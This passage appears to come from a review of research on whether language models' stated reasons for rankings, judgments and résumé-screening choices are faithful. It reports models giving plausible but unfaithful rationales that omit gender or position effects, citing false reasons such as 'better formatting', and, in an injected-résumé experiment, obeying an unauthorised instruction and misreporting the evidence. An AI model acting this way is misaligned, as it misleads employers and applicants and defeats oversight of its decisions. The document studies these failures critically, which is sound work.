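No study seems to have measured order agreement over a language model's full rankings. The studies of judges mostly cover preferences between two answers, and studies of rerankers mostly measure the quality of the order. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) has judges evaluate several summaries of the same document, but it mainly examines whether they make up their reasons after deciding.

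*How Reliable are LLMs for Reasoning on the Re-ranking task?* might seem from its title to fill this gap. In it, Islam and Zhao (2025) trained open models to reorder search results about environmental and earth science, using data from 94 experts who each ranked ten results for a query. The best model, a version of Qwen with seven billion parameters, scored 0.73 on NDCG@5, compared with 0.48 for a keyword search. Of the four training methods they compared, the best was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse results. With this method, three models reached accuracies of 78.5%, 82.0% and 85.2% for the top result.

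All of these figures measure the ranking. The trained models could produce only a score for each result, so the explanations came from a separate process. Islam and Zhao used SHAP to find the ten words or word fragments that contributed most to a result's score. They then gave GPT-4o the query, the text of that result, and the ten words or fragments with their contributions, and asked it to explain why the result had been selected. GPT-4o did not receive the other results, so it had no basis for comparing the selected result with them.

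For a query about methods of calculating carbon data, GPT-4o explained that a result had been selected because it emphasised terms related to "carbon" and "calculation". The same could probably be said of several other results for that query. Islam and Zhao judged from examples that the explanations were more coherent and relevant when GPT-4o was given the words' contributions, but they left a quantitative evaluation for future work. They also concluded that some training methods lead to better explanations than others, but they reported only accuracy and training error for the different methods.

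Other studies of rerankers also don't test whether stated comparisons match the ranking and the texts. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) warns that models may give plausible but incorrect reasons for their rankings, but it compares 22 reranking methods on ranking performance. In *LLM as Explainable Re-Ranker for Recommendation System* (2025), five people rated explanations of film rankings for clarity and persuasiveness. An explanation could score well on both and still contradict the ranking. Reason-to-Rank's text-overlap scores can't reveal such contradictions either.

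Researchers could measure order agreement with the traces that rerankers such as ReasonRank already produce. Extracting the claims would probably be the hardest part, because a program that swaps the winner and loser of a comparison would count agreement as disagreement. Such mistakes can change a study's conclusions. If Rastogi had not corrected the program that misread some of the models' choices, the main analysis would have produced six statistically significant results instead of four.

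## Whether the stated reasons affect the choice

In the second batch of complaints, the agent pursued C and left out B. Suppose it explains that C involves a larger loss. This comparison fits the order and is accurate for the two files, but the loss may not have affected the choice. Any two complaints differ in many ways, and some of the differences will favour whichever one the agent picked. A model that has read both files can therefore usually find a true advantage to cite, however it made the choice.

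People can do this too. Rastogi cites an experiment in which participants chose between faces and were then given the one they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed the switch, and the rest gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It is *unsound* if it cites something that did not influence the answer, and *incomplete* if it omits something that did. The agent's sentence about C's loss could be unsound, incomplete or both.

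Testing whether the loss mattered requires changing it and running the decision again. If the agent drops C once the two losses are equal, the size of the loss affects its choice. If the agent keeps C, the loss may or may not have mattered. Suppose C leads B by 0.3 points, and 0.2 points of that lead come from the larger loss. With equal losses, C still leads by 0.1 points and the choice stays the same, even though the loss had supplied most of the lead.

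### Adding the fact that a rival lacked

Rastogi ran a test of this kind on the small open models that had explained why they rejected a rival. It had four steps:

1. The model reads a question and several candidates with short profiles, and picks one.
2. It names a candidate it ruled out and says what that candidate's profile lacks.
3. A program adds a sentence with the missing fact to the rival's profile. The sentence comes from another candidate's profile, with the name changed.
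4. The model answers the edited question afresh, without seeing its earlier answer.

The added sentence doesn't have to be true, because the model's stated reason was only that the profile lacked the fact. But adding any sentence might change the choice. Rastogi therefore also tried an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, and also added each sentence to the profile of a third candidate that did not appear in the model's reasons. This gives a two-by-two design that varies the sentence and the candidate.

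One question was which film's director died later, *The Hole* (1960) or *Nootrukku Nooru*. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six films. Its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall*, a 1921 silent film, was that the profile did not mention the director's death. The table shows its choice after each edit.

| Added sentence | Added to *The Hole in the Wall* (the named rival) | Added to *The Subterraneans* (not mentioned) |
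|---|---|---|
| Relevant: the film "was Rollin's final film, as the director died in 2010" | Switches to *The Hole in the Wall* | Keeps *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Irrelevant: the film "was the 39th season of the Segunda División de Chile" | Keeps *Nootrukku Nooru* | Keeps *Nootrukku Nooru* |

After the switch, the model cited the new sentence as its reason. With the irrelevant sentence in the same place, it again listed the missing death as a fault. Chance variation can't explain the difference, because the models always generated the most probable next token. When Rastogi ran the unedited questions again, the choice stayed the same for all 1,264 items.

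The stated reason seems to have affected the choice in this case, but it was a poor reason. *The Hole in the Wall* is not one of the two films in the question, so the model could have rejected it on that ground alone. Instead, the model chose the film once the profile included a director's death. A faithful reason can show a supervisor a mistake in how a model decides.

### How often the added sentences changed the choice

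The experiment had three parts. Part A tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on questions with four options. Part B tested three other models, also with four options, and Part C tested the Part A models with six.

Each result is an odds ratio comparing two counts. For the named rival in Part A, only the relevant sentence moved the choice to the edited option in 25 items, and only the irrelevant sentence did so in 7. This gives a ratio of 25/7, or 3.57, with a 95% interval of 1.54 to 8.26. Rastogi corrected the p-values in the table for twelve comparisons, which makes them higher than they would be for single tests. Values below 0.05 count as significant.

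| Comparison | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant against irrelevant sentence, at the named rival | 3.57 (p = 0.021) | 1.67 (p = 1) | 2.13 (p = 0.149) |
| Relevant against irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned option | 2.83 (p = 0.243) | 3.25 (p = 0.245) | 4.40 (p = 0.017) |
| Named rival against unmentioned option, relevant sentence | 1.89 (p = 0.243) | 0.83 (p = 1) | 2.04 (p = 0.035) |
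| Named rival against unmentioned option, irrelevant sentence | 2.11 (p = 0.349) | 1.22 (p = 1) | 4.00 (p = 0.0008) |

The 3.57 figure is the best evidence that the stated reasons mattered. It comes from only the three models in Part A, although the paper's abstract attributes it to six. The effect remained when Rastogi left out each of the three in turn.

The effect is also smaller than the ratio might make it seem. Part A had about 380 usable pairs of answers, so a lead of 18 items is a difference of about five percentage points. Adding the missing fact usually changed nothing. In the 594 items where the question depended on comparing dates and the missing fact was a date, the models switched to the named rival only 59 times, or about 10%. They were probably right to keep their choice in some of the others, because a new date need not make the rival correct.

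A switch could also be a sensible response to new evidence about the question, regardless of the reason the model gave earlier. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio for the named rival in Part A was larger outside these date questions (5.33) than within them (2.25).

Part B did not replicate the result at a statistically significant level. Rastogi could not tell whether the effect was absent in the new models or the sample was too small to detect it. All three models were versions of Qwen or built on it, so they were a narrow test of whether the result generalises.

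Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to test whether adding the relevant sentence to the unmentioned option in Part A affects the choice. If a model requires every candidate's profile to include a date of death, adding the date should help any candidate that lacks one, including those the model didn't complain about. The ratio was in the expected direction but not significant after the correction (p = 0.2428). It was significant in Part C, but not when Mistral-7B was excluded (p = 0.30).

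The most significant result is from Part C, where the same irrelevant sentence drew the choice to an option more often when added to the named rival than when added to the unmentioned option (36 items against 9). The sentence's content cannot explain this difference. One possible reason is that the named rival usually started closer to winning, so a smaller disturbance was enough to change the choice. Rastogi checked 87 items in which the two options had started at similar probabilities, and the counts still favored the named rival, 8 against 1. But 85 of the 87 items came from Llama-3.1-8B, and nine changes are too few to rule this explanation out.

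The effect of location shows why the irrelevant sentence was necessary. If Rastogi had added only the missing fact, and only to the named rival's profile, some switches would have seemed to support the stated reason even though any edit to that profile might have caused them.

Rastogi also made the models answer with a single letter and recorded the probability of the edited option, which only partly matched these results. The relevant sentence again had a larger effect than the irrelevant one at both locations in all three parts. But in Part C, the irrelevant sentence raised the probability less at the named rival than at the unmentioned option, the opposite of the pattern in the choices. Rastogi tested three explanations for this disagreement and found no support for any of them.

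### Odd sentences and misread answers

The relevant and irrelevant sentences differed in more than relevance. The relevant one came from a similar profile in the same question, while the irrelevant one almost always came from elsewhere in the dataset and could be strange and obviously wrong, such as a statement that a film "was the 39th season" of a football league. On average, the models' probabilities for the words in the two kinds of sentence differed by a factor of about three.

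This matters because a model might be less likely to choose a profile that contains a bizarre sentence. The irrelevant sentence would then cause few switches because it was odd, and the relevant one would look more effective by comparison. In the one-third of items whose two sentences were closest in fluency, the ratio at the named rival in Part A fell from 3.57 to 2.00 (p = 0.099 before any correction). Using fewer items also makes significance harder to reach, so this doesn't show that fluency produced the effect. Rastogi concludes that the comparisons bound an effect but do not establish one.

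The program that misread some of the models' choices also misread the film example before Rastogi corrected it. It recorded *The Hole in the Wall* as the choice after the irrelevant edit. Without the correction, both sentences would have appeared to cause a switch, so this item would have given no evidence that the content mattered.

Even without these problems, the experiment would not fully explain the original decision. Answering the edited question is a second decision, and Rastogi writes that it is unknown whether the stated reason caused the first one. The method also tests only claims that something is missing. To test whether C's larger loss mattered, the supervisor would have to change an amount already in the file.

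### Replacing a reranker's reasoning trace

A rationale written after the choice cannot have influenced it, even if it correctly describes what did. A reranker writes its reasoning trace before the ranking, so the trace can affect the result. One way to test whether it does is to replace the trace with other text and see whether the ranking changes.

Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), in *Re$^3$Rank*, did this with an unusual reranker. One model reads a question and 50 passages and writes a trace. A second model, the scorer, reads the same material followed by the trace, but it does not write an order. Instead, a program measures the scorer's *attention*, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word as it processes a new one. The score of passage i is

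$$r_i = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\,\sum_{j \in P_i} A_{t,j}$$

Here T is the set of word positions in the trace, $P_i$ is the set of word positions in the passage, and $A_{t,j}$ is the attention from position t to position j. The program averages this over two selected parts of the network and sorts the passages by score. If 12% of the trace's attention goes to one passage and 5% to another, the first ranks higher.

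Yan and colleagues kept the trained scorer fixed and changed only the text used in place of the trace. They repeated the shorter texts until they were as long as the original trace, which averaged 881 tokens. The table gives recall for the top three passages (Recall@3), averaged over nine sets of questions.

| Text that the scorer read | Recall@3 |
|---|---|
| The full trace | 76.70 |
| The trace without passage numbers | 76.65 |
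| A summary of the evidence in the trace, repeated | 75.89 |
| The question, repeated | 75.57 |
| Keywords from the trace, repeated | 75.17 |
| Passage numbers from the trace, repeated | 75.15 |
| A neutral sentence about looking through the passages, repeated | 74.50 |
| The trace for a different question | 70.82 |

The content of the trace affected the ranking, since a trace for the wrong question lowered the score by almost six points. But the right trace scored only about one point higher than repeating the question. Even the neutral sentence scored fairly well, because the scorer's internal state at each word carries information from the question and passages before it.

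Removing the passage numbers from the trace made almost no difference. Explicit comparisons, such as "passage 3 is better than passage 7", normally require those numbers, so they probably contributed little. The names of people, places and works that the question left out mattered more. Deleting the ones needed for the answer reduced Recall@3 to 76.11. Adding only those names to the question raised it to 77.78, with about 20 tokens of text instead of 881. GPT-6-luna had access to the correct answers when it picked the names, so a real search system couldn't do the same. The trace therefore seems to help partly by identifying what a useful passage should contain, which doesn't require comparing passages.

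Results with very short traces support the same conclusion. Without a trace, the scorer measures attention from the question in its usual place, and Recall@3 is 4.51 points lower than with the full trace. The first 64 tokens of the trace recovered 67% of that difference. The prompt contains 50 passages, and 64 tokens are only enough to compare a few of them.

These results may not apply to ordinary rerankers. The scorer never has to use a claim such as "passage 3 is better", whereas a model that writes its ranking after its trace might follow every comparison in it. Yan and colleagues also trained the first model only to improve the ranking, and they warn that people may not be able to read its traces.

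### Ranking with less reasoning, or none

Another approach is to compare rerankers that write traces with rerankers that don't. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking*, trained both kinds from the same Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion parameters. For listwise ranking, they used ReasonRank's training data and reward. One version wrote a trace before the order, and the other wrote only the order.

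The versions without traces ranked slightly better. On BRIGHT, a test collection of searches that require reasoning, the larger model had an average NDCG@10 of 27.1 without traces and 25.9 with them. On BEIR, a more general collection, the averages were 41.8 and 39.9. The smaller model's averages were also about one point higher without traces. Traces improved the ranking of examples used in training, from 86.9 to 87.6, but made the quality more variable. In the version published in 2026, Lu and colleagues conclude that listwise reasoning did not improve results on familiar or unfamiliar kinds of search.

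Models of this size can therefore rank at least as well without writing any comparisons, so any comparing they do must happen in their internal computation. But the two versions were trained separately, and a model trained to write a trace may still come to rely on it.

Some reasoning rerankers do much better than models that rank directly, but it is hard to attribute the improvement to the reasoning alone. In Liu and Li's tests, Rank-K averaged 52.5 when reranking keyword search results, while RankZephyr, which writes no reasoning trace, averaged 42.4. The gap came mostly from news articles translated into English. Rank-K is also more than four times as large as RankZephyr, so size and training could account for the difference.

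Liu and Li found that longer responses did not improve Rank-K's rankings. On one set of web searches, ranking quality stayed at about 64 as the average response grew from 835 to 5,131 tokens. If the comparisons in a trace determine the ranking, we might expect more of them to produce a better order.

Part of the extra text comes after the order has settled. Rank-K writes several provisional rankings in a trace, and on average 21% of them came after the last new one. Of the distinct rankings, 29% appeared more than once. In one trace, the model ranks three passages, expresses doubt, checks again and returns to essentially the same order. The comparisons in the second check did not produce that order, because the model had already written it, but the check could have found a mistake. After Liu and Li trained the model on shorter traces, the share of rankings that came after the last new one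 fell to 13%, and the share of distinct rankings that appeared more than once fell to 19%.

### How a rationale changes a separate score

Pointwise rerankers give clearer evidence that writing a reason can change a score. *Beyond Polarization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models that judge a passage immediately with models that first explain their judgment. After training, direct judgment usually gave the better ranking, including in models with 32 billion parameters. On one set of web searches, Qwen3-32B's rankings scored 73.7 without a rationale and 70.1 with one.

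They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model to give its judgment both before and after the rationale. The two judgments were worded identically, so any difference in the ranking came from the model's confidence in them. Ranking by the first judgment scored 72.7, and ranking by the second scored 68.2. Scores also fell on the two other test sets, from 69.2 to 66.0 and from 22.0 to 19.5.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model loses some information when it puts its judgment into words. Suppose a model is first 90% confident that one passage is relevant and 70% confident about another. It then writes a paragraph for each, arguing that the passage is relevant, and ends up 99% confident about both. It still judges both passages relevant, but its confidence no longer ranks one above the other. Consistent with this, further training made the explained judgments as accurate as the direct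 ones in most tests, but their rankings remained worse.

The result of the experiment with two judgments has another possible explanation. The second judgment may be largely a copy of the first, and a model can assign very high probability to repeating a word it has already written. That could make the second score less informative regardless of what text came between the judgments. Replacing the rationale with neutral text would help separate the two explanations.

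These models see one passage at a time, so their rationales contain no comparisons to test. The results concern whether reasons for separate judgments preserve the small differences that determine the ranking. If the complaints agent wrote a favourable paragraph about each complaint before scoring it, the paragraphs could make it harder to distinguish complaints that deserve similar scores.

To test directly whether a comparison in a listwise trace affects the order, a researcher could stop the model just before it writes the order, change "passage 3 is more useful than passage 7" to the opposite, and let the model continue. As a control, they would reword the sentence without changing its meaning. If only the reversal made passage 7 overtake passage 3, the written comparison would have affected the order. None of these reranking studies made that change.

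### Influences that the reasons omit

Testing the stated reasons cannot reveal an influence that the model never mentions. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, described as highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and had excellent problem-solving skills. The model chose B in 74% of 100 trials. One of its explanations included the point that only B's description mentioned problem-solving skills.

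This comparison names the rival, fits the choice and is true of the text. The experimenters then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. The share of times the model chose B fell from 74% to 30%. In one of the new explanations, the model credited A with more life and work experience as a 54-year-old, although A had also been 54 in the first version. More than 80% of the explanations mentioned skills or traits and more than 60% mentioned age, but none mentioned gender.

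Luo and colleagues propose a way to stop omitted information from influencing the answer. A second language model helps with three of the four steps:

1. The second model lists the pieces of information in the question, such as age, gender and skills.
2. The original model answers and explains, and the second model identifies which pieces the explanation gives as reasons.
3. The second model deletes everything else from the question.
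4. The original model answers the shortened question afresh, and the user receives only this new answer and explanation.

In the nurse example, the method would delete the candidates' genders because the explanation did not rely on them. This changes the decision to fit the explanation rather than correcting the explanation. It makes sense when the deleted information should not have counted.

Luo and colleagues first tested the method on multiple-choice questions in which the user hints at an answer, selecting those where the hint had changed the model's choice. Their main measure was the correlation between how much each piece of information affected the answers and how often the explanations credited it. The method raised this correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised it only to 0.48 and 0.57,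 respectively. The method was not tested on hiring decisions.

The improvement was smaller on 100 questions about social stereotypes, which are closer to the nurse example because each describes two people or groups. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B and from 0.73 to 0.80 for Qwen3.5-27B, but hardly changed for Qwen3.5-9B (0.78 to 0.79). The uncertainty ranges overlapped in every case. The number of strong but rarely mentioned influences fell from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B. It did not fall for Qwen3.5-9B because the information cited in its reasons varied between runs, which changed what the method deleted.

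The method does not address unsound reasons, because information that the model cites but does not use stays in the question. It also treats pieces of information as independent. If the second model deletes an applicant's gender but leaves in the name of a women's college, gender could still influence the choice.

The method is also harder to apply to listwise decisions. The complaints agent's original paragraphs discussed only the two winners. Applied strictly, the method would delete everything about the three losing complaints, leaving the agent nothing to compare the winners with. The method would need rationales that cover the losing complaints too, or a rule for deleting the same kind of information from every file. It also could not remove the influence of a complaint's place in the prompt, because every list has an order.

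## Rationales in the screening of job applicants

Suppose the consumer office wants to hire a case handler and has five applications but time to interview only two people. A language model could help in two common ways, which allow different kinds of rationale.

In *score-and-shortlist* screening, the model reads each résumé separately, alongside the job description, and scores it. A program sorts the scores, and the office invites the top two applicants. Any reason the model gives for a score is pointwise, because its input doesn't include the other résumés. A rejected applicant could learn from that reason what their résumé lacked, but not what the successful applicants had instead.

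In *direct comparison*, the model reads two or more résumés together and chooses the strongest applicant. Its explanation can mention the other applicants, but covers only the résumés in that prompt. Comparing five applicants in pairs could give the office ten separate explanations, which it would still have to combine into a shortlist.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested six versions of these designs, which they call decision interfaces.

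| Interface | Possible answers | Résumés in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Shortlist or reject | 1 |
| Ordinal | A rating from 1 to 5 | 1 |
| Scalar | A score from 0 to 100 | 1 |
| Rubric | Present, absent or unclear, for each qualification | 1 |
| Pairwise | The stronger applicant, or a tie | 2 |
| Listwise | A ranking | 4 |

### Judging one applicant at a time

For each of 14 jobs in India, Roy and colleagues started with a résumé that contained only the required qualifications. They made 14 variants of each résumé by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Human experts agreed with the intended order of the résumés in 79.6% of 186 judgments. Four open models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) assessed every résumé 20 times.

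The scores out of 100 were the most sensitive to these changes. When a résumé lost three required qualifications, every model gave it a lower average score for at least 13 of the 14 jobs. With the binary interface, DeepSeek-V4-Pro shortlisted the weaker résumé less often for 12 jobs, but Nemotron-3-Ultra did so for only two.

For a backend software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones. But the model shortlisted every version every time, so an employer who saw only that decision could not tell these applicants apart.

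A completed rubric is a pointwise rationale in the form of a checklist. The models reliably detected preferred qualifications that Roy and colleagues had added, but they were worse at detecting the removal of a required one, with rates ranging from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If a model marks a missing skill as present, an employer comparing two applicants' rubrics will overlook a real difference between them. Some of these errors may be reasonable inferences, since a résumé that no longer mentions a skill can still describe work that normally requires it.

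Separate scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to qualifications. GPT-OSS-120B scored the same weakened IT résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Roy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two categories of Indian surname they compared, and they chose this example after seeing the results, so the gap could be ordinary variation. Either way, a paragraph about the résumé's qualifications would fit either score.

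A detailed rationale doesn't guarantee that the model will distinguish between applicants. In *You Are Rejected!*, Fu and Shi (2025) studied a 216-item personality questionnaire for software engineers, rather than résumés. Nine models played recruiter and judged nine completed questionnaires, one at a time. Other models had filled in eight, and the ninth contained the reference answers. Fu and Shi prompted each judge to describe the applicant's main traits, strengths and risks, then choose "Strongly Recommend", "Recommend with Reservations" or "Not Recommended".

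GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat rated all nine applicants "Strongly Recommend", and none of the nine judges rated anyone "Not Recommended". An employer with two vacancies who relied on GPT-4o would have nine favourable assessments but no ranking of the applicants.

The identical ratings may be partly justified, because the models that filled in the questionnaires were told to look like ideal candidates and most of their answers were similar. However, the reference answers received the same rating, although their correlations with the answers of the 12 models tested were only 0.16 to 0.78. GPT-5-chat could also give lower ratings. When it and Qwen2.5-32B judged two human volunteers, both volunteers received "Recommend with Reservations". Fu and Shi ran each evaluation only once, and a three-point scale leaves little room to separate good applicants.

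One of the printed assessments of a volunteer shows how specific a pointwise rationale can be. It cites numerical answers, including a 9 out of 9 for punctuality and a 3 for making friends. An employer could check each answer against the questionnaire and still not know whether a more punctual person had applied.

### Choosing between equally qualified applicants

Direct comparison at least gives the model the information it needs to explain a preference. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested what happens when there is no good reason to prefer either applicant. They constructed their pairs of résumés in four steps:

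1. A language model extracts the required and preferred qualifications from a real job advertisement.
2. It writes a basic résumé that meets all the requirements and has no other qualifications.
3. For an unequal pair, it makes a second version with one to three qualifications added or removed.
4. For an equal pair, it rewords and restructures the basic résumé without changing the qualifications. Each copy then gets a name, or an award or professional role, that suggests the applicant's race and gender.

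Nine models compared the pairs. The prompt was to write a justification of one or two sentences, followed by "first", "second" or, if the applicants were equally qualified, "ABSTAIN". The table gives the results for software engineering jobs.

| Model | Unequal pairs: chose the better applicant | Unequal pairs: declined to choose | Equal pairs: declined to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 12% | 18% |
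| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 26% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 4% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89% | 9% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 20% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 4% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 3% | 95% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90% | 9% | 90% |

A model that often declines to choose may not be distinguishing equal candidates from unequal ones. Llama 3.3 70B declined on 96% of the equal pairs, but also on 26% of the unequal ones. When Castleman and colleagues built pairs from real résumés posted on Reddit, it declined on 57% of the unequal pairs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished equal from unequal pairs much better, while Llama 3.1 8B declined on both at nearly the same rate.

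These rates also depend on the job and the prompt. For wind turbine technicians, GPT-5 declined on 66% of equal pairs of a man and a woman, and GPT-4o-mini declined on 18%. For software jobs, Gemma 3 12B's rate on equal pairs rose from 37% to 89% when the researchers rephrased the instructions by hand without changing their meaning.

Castleman and colleagues also read some of the justifications. They found that models sometimes acknowledged that the applicants were equally qualified but then chose one for a false reason, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés had similar formatting. They don't report how often this happened.

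A justification like this would pass two of the checks from earlier sections. It compares the applicants, since "better" can only mean better than the other résumé, and it supports the applicant the model chose. But it fails the check against the texts and conflicts with the instructions, under which a model should abstain if it considers the applicants equally qualified.

We can't tell what decided these cases. It could have been the position of the résumés, their wording, the names or awards, or chance. Some of the formatting claims may also have been true. The prompt for rewording a résumé included instructions to restructure it and use "clean, beautiful formatting", which could have produced small differences in layout.

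Castleman and colleagues suspect that models choose arbitrarily because their training rewards decisive answers. The order of the instructions may also contribute. The instruction to justify a choice comes before any mention of abstaining, which suggests that the model will make a choice. Rastogi's request for a rejected candidate rested on a similar assumption.

Models also made the opposite mistake of treating unequal applicants as equal. For the median model, 93% of the errors on unequal pairs were refusals to choose. In one case, seven of eight models declined to choose between an applicant with a Harvard computer science degree and one with no education listed. The advertisement accepted "equivalent practical experience" in place of a degree, so the models may have counted both applicants as meeting the requirement. But an explanation that only called them equally qualified would leave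 out the one difference that the researchers had introduced.

Errors were most common when the applicants differed by only one qualification. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better applicant in 87% or 93% of these pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 44% or 50%. The comparisons of similar answers discussed earlier showed the same weakness.

### The order of the résumés

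When applicants are in the same prompt, a model can give reasons that compare them, but the order of the résumés can also affect its choice. In Roy and colleagues' pairwise test, all four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. They report the difference as 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but don't specify whether these are percentage points.

When the stronger résumé came first, each model chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker applicant was more likely to win in that order, but this doesn't necessarily follow, because the models could also declare a tie.

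The pattern was similar for groups of four, tested in all 24 possible orders. The strongest résumé was most likely to win when it came last, and less likely the closer it was to the top. Lin and colleagues found the opposite preference, for early options, in Llama-3.1-8B, so an employer would have to test the model it planned to use.

Castleman and colleagues randomised the order of each pair, which keeps a model's preference for one position from systematically favouring one group. But this doesn't protect individual applicants. If an employer runs each comparison only once, each applicant appears in only one position, and a plausible reason for the result may conceal the effect of that position.

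Suppose the consumer office's model compares applicants P and Q. When P is listed first, it chooses Q and gives the rationale that Q has handled more complaints. When Q is listed first, it chooses P and gives the rationale that P knows consumer law better. Both reasons could be true, and each would look sensible on its own. The office would have to see both to learn that neither advantage had determined the choice. It could then treat the pair as a tie and ask a person to decide.

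For pairs and groups, Roy and colleagues report only the models' choices, so we don't know whether the models' reasons changed in this way. The other applicants' qualifications can matter as well as their positions, as in the 2024 hiring experiment described earlier.

### Whether asking for an explanation changes the outcome

Employers might hope that a model will judge applicants more carefully if it has to explain its decision. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with and without asking them to write a two- or three-sentence explanation before deciding.

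They wrote a neutral résumé for each of 100 jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and one of two genders. For example, a version might mention Mandarin and a robotics club, or Malay and volunteering at a mosque. The work experience and education stayed the same, and none of the jobs required a particular language.

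In direct comparison, the model compared each version with the neutral résumé for the same job twice, swapping their positions. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If the added details made no difference, every group's win rate (WR) would be 0.5. In score-and-shortlist screening, the model scored all 41 résumés for a job separately, from 1 to 100. Tan and colleagues calculated each group's *top-score rate* (TSR), the share of jobs for which a résumé from that group received the highest score. Ties for the highest score counted, so the ideal rate was 100%.

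They summarised each model's results with two measures. For direct comparison, these were

$$\text{gap} = \max_g \text{WR}_g - \min_g \text{WR}_g, \qquad \text{deviation} = \frac{|\overline{\text{WR}} - 0.5|}{0.5}$$

where g is a demographic group and the bar denotes an average over groups. The score-and-shortlist measures were equivalent, but used the top-score rate and its ideal of 100%. The table gives the averages for the 18 models, with lower values closer to the ideal.

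| Measure | No explanation | With explanation | Models that improved | Models that got worse | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison: gap | 0.065 | 0.072 | 9 | 9 | 1.000 |
| Direct comparison: deviation | 0.201 | 0.222 | 6 | 12 | 0.238 |
| Score and shortlist: gap | 0.063 | 0.072 | 8 | 10 | 0.815 |
| Score and shortlist: deviation | 0.702 | 0.759 | 9 | 9 | 1.000 |

All four averages rose, and Tan and colleagues conclude that asking for explanations may amplify bias. The evidence for this is weak. The gap between the most and least favoured groups grew by less than one percentage point in both designs, and about half the models improved. None of the p-values was close to significance. They come from sign tests, which check whether more models moved in one direction than we would expect by chance. These tests ignore the size of each change, so they could miss a large effect confined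 to a few models. In direct comparison, the gap shrank for nine models and grew for nine, so the average rose because the increases were larger, on average, than the decreases.

The deviation measure also doesn't directly measure bias between groups. In direct comparison, a model could have a high deviation because it prefers any résumé with hobbies and activities to one without them, whichever group they suggest. In score-and-shortlist screening, the average top-score rate fell from about 30% to 24% when the models explained their scores. This could happen if writing an explanation makes a model's scores for similar résumés vary more, leaving fewer ties for first place. A smaller share of applicants would then get the top score, but not necessarily because of their ethnicity or gender.

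The paper's other conclusion, that asking for explanations is not a reliable way to reduce bias, has better support. Asking for them seems to have reduced bias in some models and increased it in others. An employer who asks for explanations to make decisions more transparent may therefore also change who gets an interview.

The bias was clearer than the effect of explanations. The models broadly agreed on the order of the groups, with résumés suggesting Chinese men most often at the top and those suggesting Indian or Malay applicants generally near the bottom. In a separate test of four models, the résumés differed only in the stated language, and every model chose the version associated with Chinese applicants most often.

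Tan and colleagues' results concern verdicts and scores, so they don't show whether the explanations mentioned these influences. An explanation that cited an applicant's Mandarin as a strength could be faithful and still reveal a criterion that the employer never set. An explanation that discussed only work experience would be incomplete, as in the nurse example.

### What a fidelity check compares

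Roy and colleagues did examine stated reasons, in a second experiment about unauthorised instructions. The model read one résumé and had to shortlist the applicant only if the résumé met every mandatory requirement. The model also reported, with reasons, whether it did. The researchers tried to manipulate the result, for instance by adding to the résumé, in some runs, a claim that the manager had already selected this applicant and an instruction to mark every requirement as met.

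Roy and colleagues' fidelity check compares the model's stated assessment with the résumé and with what each user had permission to change. If the résumé shows no SQL experience, the model should report that the requirement is not met, even if an authorised administrator waives it. They state that the check does not establish whether an explanation reflects the model's internal computation, so it is not a test of faithfulness.

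The check covered 2,191 comparisons, which seem to be between ordinary and manipulated runs on the same résumé rather than between two applicants. The manipulation reversed the decision in 93 of them, and the justification had a new problem in all 93. The decision stayed the same in the other 2,098, and the justification had a new problem in only eight of those (0.4%).

The 100% figure is less surprising than it looks because the résumé's evidence was the same in both runs. If the original decision was right, the reversed one was wrong, so the model had to misreport the evidence or give reasons that contradicted its decision. Either would count as a problem. According to the paper's abstract, models' decisions and justifications often diverge, but new problems appeared in only 101 of the 2,191 comparisons, or 4.6%. That figure also excludes problems already present in the ordinary runs, so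 it doesn't measure how often an employer should expect bad reasons in everyday screening.

These runs could also have provided a limited test of faithfulness. In one printed example, an unauthorised request changed the decision from reject to shortlist, and the model changed its report from "not met" to "met" and gave a new explanation to match. Nothing else had changed, so we know the request influenced the decision. Recording whether each explanation mentioned the request would have completed the influence-and-mention test described in the first section.

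### Whether the reasons mention other applicants

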